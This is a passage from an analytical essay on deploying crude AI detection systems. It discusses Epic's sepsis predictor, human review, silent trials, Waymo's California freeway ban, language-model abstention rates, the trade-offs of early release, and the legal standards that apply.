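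Epic disputed the results, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The disagreement was partly about what counts as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but relied on billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to be useful to doctors.

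The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, in a later study comparing hospitals, the predictor did worse where there were more sepsis cases, cancer patients and patients with several conditions. Many of the patients with cancer or several conditions are probably hard negatives, since other serious illnesses can produce vital signs and blood results similar to those of sepsis.

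In November 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which hospitals can tune on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The chance that it scored a patient with sepsis above one without was between 82% and 92%, depending on the site, compared with 65% to 84% for the old version, which kept running in the background. With each version's threshold set to catch 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of the patients the new version flagged had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old one.

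The new version discriminates better, but most of its alerts are still false. The table gives the results by site. The number of patients flagged per day is calculated from the published figures.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (6 hospitals) | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Patients flagged per day | about 50 | about 10 | about 70 | about 14 |
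| Sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The same score means different things at different hospitals, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get far more misses or false alarms than it expected. The last row also matters because the researchers excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis in their first hour, since the predictor is unreliable in that hour without a blood count. At Michigan, catching 60% of the remaining cases means catching about 42% of all cases.

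How good the new version looks also depends on how a hospital plans to respond to its alerts. Staff handle 4 to 8 alerts for each true one if they put flagged patients on a watchlist for the rest of the stay, but 21 to 35 if they want to find patients who will develop sepsis within 12 hours. A watchlist is therefore easier to justify than an urgent bedside visit, because its alerts are more often right and a mistake is less serious.

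None of this shows that patients do better. Wong and colleagues didn't design their study to measure deaths or other outcomes.

### How much can human reviewers check?

Human review is the most common safeguard for a crude system, but reviewers quickly run out of time. Epic's sepsis predictor flags about 50 patients a day at Michigan, and about seven of them would have sepsis. If a nurse needs ten minutes to assess each patient, the assessments take more than eight hours. Once the nurse's day is full, each extra false alarm delays another patient's assessment, so c must include that delay as well as the ten minutes of work.

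Hospitals can suppress repeat alerts for a set period, such as eight hours, after the first one. Wong and colleagues found that this would greatly reduce the number of alerts, but it can't make the remaining ones more accurate.

Reviewers are also more likely to miss a target when targets are rare. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searched cluttered images for tools, a task similar to checking baggage X-rays. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. The share of real guns among a gun detector's alarms is closer to 1% than to half. In the earlier cascade, a reviewer was assumed to pass on 95% of real guns. If the first reviewer missed 30% of them, that reviewer would pass on only about 6 of the 9 guns the detector flagged.

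People may also defer to the software. Radiologists who worked both with and without computer-aided detection caught fewer cancers with it, and Omnilert's reviewers confirmed the software's mistake at Kenwood. An organisation can test its reviewers' attention by adding staged guns or known sepsis cases to their queue. Reviewers would then also see positive cases more often, which should help them notice the real ones.

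Review works best when the software has already removed most of the harmless cases. A very crude detector needs reviewers the most, but it also makes their job hardest because it leaves so many harmless cases for them to check.

### Silent trials and reversible actions

In a silent trial, a system processes real cases but nobody acts on the results. False alarms therefore do almost no harm, and the organisation learns how many the system produces. Researchers in Britain learned from such a trial that Google's breast-screening system needed a new threshold.

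A silent trial also keeps the system from influencing its own test. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis based partly on whether doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to order both, which makes the alert more likely to count as correct. The researchers found no rise in recorded sepsis after the new version arrived, which suggests the effect was small.

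They would have preferred to run both versions silently at the same time, but couldn't because the hospitals already depended on the predictor for patient care. A silent trial is therefore easiest before a system goes live. But it can't show how people will respond to the alerts. For example, a principal might act on an alert that reviewers have already cancelled.

Making an action reversible lowers c directly. YouTube can restore a video that its software wrongly removed, and a nurse can take a patient off a watchlist. But somebody has to notice a mistake before it can be reversed, and most owners of removed videos never appealed. Some actions also cause harm immediately, as when police point guns at a teenager.

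### Waymo and the freeway closures

Developers can also deploy a system before it can make every distinction by restricting where it operates. Waymo allowed its driverless taxis on freeways in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

Waymo's overall record is good. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) reports the company's estimate that its cars had 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had over about 271 million miles. With an 82% reduction, that implies about 0.7 such crashes per million miles instead of 3.8. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study of roughly 50 million miles that found a somewhat smaller difference, with 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo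 and 4.06 for human drivers.

On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Another appeared to try to get around a traffic break, in which highway patrol officers hold back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on November 11, calling its driverless operations there "an imminent hazard to public safety". KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* (2026) reports that the department had already imposed restrictions and corrective measures after similar incidents in May, and that the ban will last until Waymo shows it has fixed the problem.

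Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every market where it offered them (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Safety problems had already halted its California freeway rides once that year. Waymo issued a recall later in November (Chen, 2026, *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*).

A closed lane is a hard negative for a self-driving car. It has the same surface and markings as an open one, but there may be people working in it. The crash statistics and the ban are compatible, because an average over all miles barely reflects what happens in rare places. If one mile in 10,000 ran through a closure, and Waymo's cars were 100 times as likely as a human driver to cause an injury there, the company's overall reduction in injury crashes would fall only from 82% to 81%. Crash counts also leave out cars that enter a closure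 without hitting anyone.

The ban is also crude, since it covers every mile of freeway to keep the cars out of a few closures. A regulator could instead allow freeways and forbid only the closures, but closures move, and the ban exists because the cars fail to recognise them. A restricted setting only works as a safeguard if the system or its operator can reliably tell where the setting ends, as they can with freeways by using a map.

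If Waymo's cars are also safer than human drivers on ordinary stretches of freeway, the ban will lead to some extra crashes. The victims would be drivers and passengers, while the ban mostly protects construction workers, who never chose to take a driverless taxi and gain little from it. That is one reason to give the workers' safety more weight than the cost rule does.

### Declining to answer

A system that knows when it is likely to be wrong can abstain and pass the case to someone else. Leading language models differ greatly in how often they do so. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, asks them difficult factual questions. Of the questions GPT-6.2 Astra failed to answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer to 59% instead of admitting that it didn't know (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). The figure for Gemini 4 Argon was 4%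 (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026).

Models that answer more questions correctly don't seem to guess less often. GPT-6.2 Astra answered more questions correctly than any other model except Claude Fable 5.2, but it guessed more often than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, whose guessing rate was 50%. Gemini 4 Carbon's share of correct answers was 10 percentage points higher than Argon's, but its guessing rate was 11%, up from 4%.

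Argon's results show that it can recognise many of the questions it would get wrong. A low rate of guessing isn't enough to show this, because a model with a high threshold for answering may also decline many questions it could have got right. But Argon answered 48% of the questions correctly and about 2% wrongly, so it was right in about 96% of its attempts. If it had declined questions at random, it would have scored about 96% by answering all of them, and no leading model comes close to that.

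Abstention still has a cost. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) compares Argon with GPT-6 Astra on what appears to be an earlier version of the test, on which Argon guessed more often. The published percentages work out as follows:

| Per 1,000 questions | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 630 | 189 | 181 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 500 | 75 | 425 |

The test's overall score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, and on that measure the two models are nearly tied. If a wrong answer does k times as much harm as a right answer does good, Argon is the better choice when k is above about 1.14, and GPT-6 Astra is better when k is below that. GPT-6 Astra is probably the better choice for a pub quiz. For drug doses, where k might be 100, both models would do more harm than good if nobody checked their answers.

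Under the cost rule, a model should answer a question if its chance of being right exceeds k / (1 + k), where k is the harm of a wrong answer divided by the benefit of a right one. That threshold is 50% when k is 1 and 90% when k is 9. But many tests give no credit for declining and take nothing off for a wrong answer, which makes k zero and guessing always the best policy. Artificial Analysis (2025) argues that such tests encourage developers to build models that attempt everything. When Artificial Analysis launched its own test in November 2025, all but three of the models tested were more likely to answer a difficult question wrongly than correctly.

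Abstention also fails if a model is confident when it is wrong, as the psychiatric triage chatbots were about the emergencies they missed. Somebody also has to be available to take the cases the model declines. A chatbot can say "I don't know" without much harm, but a car that stops in a freeway lane when its confidence is low creates a new danger.

### Release now or wait?

The main argument for early release is that delay also leads to injuries. If Waymo's estimate is right, every 100 million miles that its cars drive in place of people prevents about 310 injury-causing crashes. A company that waited until its cars recognised every road closure would have given up that benefit on all the open roads.

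Delaying deployment may not settle whether a system is safe. American traffic causes a little over one death per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars have a lower death rate, a company would need to drive them roughly 250 million miles without a death. It can't realistically do that before it deploys them.

Deploying a system also reveals hard negatives that developers often can't think of in advance. They might not imagine a teenager holding a chip bag near his hip, or a highway patrol car weaving across lanes to slow the traffic behind it. Once such a case has occurred, they can add it to the training data.

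This argument is weaker than it sounds. A case is useful for training only if somebody finds out the right answer, and a gun detector leaves no record of the guns it misses. Experience doesn't guarantee a fix either. Waymo's cars drove into construction zones in May and again in November, despite measures taken in between. Developers can also collect many hard negatives without exposing anyone to the system's mistakes, by running it silently or with a human driver at the wheel.

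The case for waiting is strongest when a release is hard to undo. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan test and almost three years after Epic released its improved predictor, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original. American hospitals kept using computer-aided detection for mammograms for even longer after studies had found no benefit. Staff get used to a tool, other procedures come to depend on it, and replacing it takes unbudgeted time and money.

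Suppose a crude tool produces a benefit of 10 a year, and a better one that arrives in two years will produce 100 a year. Over five years, a hospital that waits for the better tool gets 300. A hospital that buys the crude tool now and is stuck with it for all five years gets 50. If it could switch as soon as the better tool arrived, it would get 320. Early use is therefore much easier to justify if the buyer can leave the contract cheaply, and it would be sensible to negotiate those terms before signing.

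Until the discriminating version arrives, most of the harm falls on people in borderline cases, such as patients whose illness resembles sepsis, workers in a closed lane, and students holding something dark and shiny. Better average results don't compensate them. A fair policy would at least start with actions that do these people little harm and delay harsher ones until the system has passed a test that includes cases like theirs.

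### Why developers and buyers move early

Organisations that decide on a release usually bear only part of the harm from false alarms. In the school example, sending officers to a false alarm causes harm of 500, so at least 4.8% of alarms must be true to justify sending them. If the school and its supplier bear only a tenth of that harm, their own threshold is 0.5%. If 0.9% of alarms are true, sending officers looks reasonable to them even though it does far more harm than good overall. Lawsuits like the one over Kenwood can shift some of the harm back to the decision-makers.

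After a shooting, people will ask why the school had no detector or why the principal ignored an alert. A false alarm usually gets much less attention, so an official who wants to avoid criticism has a reason to buy a detector early and respond to every alert.

Hospitals had sensible reasons to adopt a sepsis predictor. Sepsis is a leading cause of death in hospitals, treatment guidelines strongly recommend screening for it, and Epic's predictor came with software that many hospitals already used. Testing it properly would have taken time and money, and Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly skip that step. When one hospital pays to test a tool, all the others benefit from the results, so too few will volunteer.

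Outside tests are slow compared with the pace of releases. The Michigan results appeared about three years after the first version of the predictor, and the four-site results more than three years after the second. OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Sol with GPT-6.1 Sol after seven days, according to Artificial Analysis. If a hospital waited for a study of the exact language model it was thinking of buying, the model would probably be obsolete by the time the study came out.

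Buyers often can't tell a crude capability from a discriminating one. A vendor can truthfully report good results on a test with few negative cases that resemble positives, as Epic did with billing codes. A payer may also pay for a tool's use without requiring better outcomes, as Medicare did with mammograms. Buyers will learn more by asking for the positive predictive value at their own base rate, and for results on look-alike negatives, than by asking for accuracy.

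### What the law requires

In some fields the law sets the standard instead of leaving it to whoever operates the system. The law of war comes closest to requiring a discriminating capability outright. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, from 1977, requires armed forces to distinguish between civilians and combatants at all times. It bans weapons that can't be directed at a specific military target, and requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify their targets. If they are unsure whether a person is a civilian, they must treat the person as one.

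That last provision in effect makes abstention compulsory. If a commander thinks that killing a particular combatant would prevent great harm, the cost rule might require very little confidence in the target's identity, but the Protocol still doesn't permit an attack while the doubt remains. It sets no percentage, so lawyers can disagree about how much doubt rules out an attack.

The Protocol also protects soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. They are extremely hard for a machine to tell from lawful targets, because they wear the same uniform as the soldiers beside them. A weapon that recognises people, or even uniforms, but can't make this distinction has only the crude capability. The United States hasn't ratified the Protocol, but it accepts the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants.

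The European Union's AI Act puts more weight on human oversight. It classes some uses as high-risk, including the triage of emergency patients. Developers of these systems must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, tell users what it is, and design the system so that a person can understand its limits, override it and stop it. The Act also mentions the danger that people will rely too heavily on a machine's output. Systems that identify people at a distance by their faces or other physical features must be used as part of a cascade, in which two people separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. There are some exceptions for police and border control.

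These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them to December 2, 2027 for most high-risk uses, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. For now, a European hospital that buys a triage system can't rely on the Act to ensure that the system's maker has met them.

Errors get the most direct scrutiny in medical-device review. Under the FDA's rules for software that marks suspicious areas on medical images, a manufacturer must show that the software improves its users' performance. The test must include enough cases from important groups, such as patients with other conditions that could confuse the software, so it effectively requires hard negatives. But manufacturers bring most AI devices to the American market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to a device already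 on sale, which usually doesn't require evidence that patients do better.

Some software also reaches patients before the rules are clear. In 2022 the FDA issued guidance that treats software as a medical device if it raises an alarm for a life-threatening condition such as sepsis. By then, hospitals had been using Epic's sepsis predictor for about four years.
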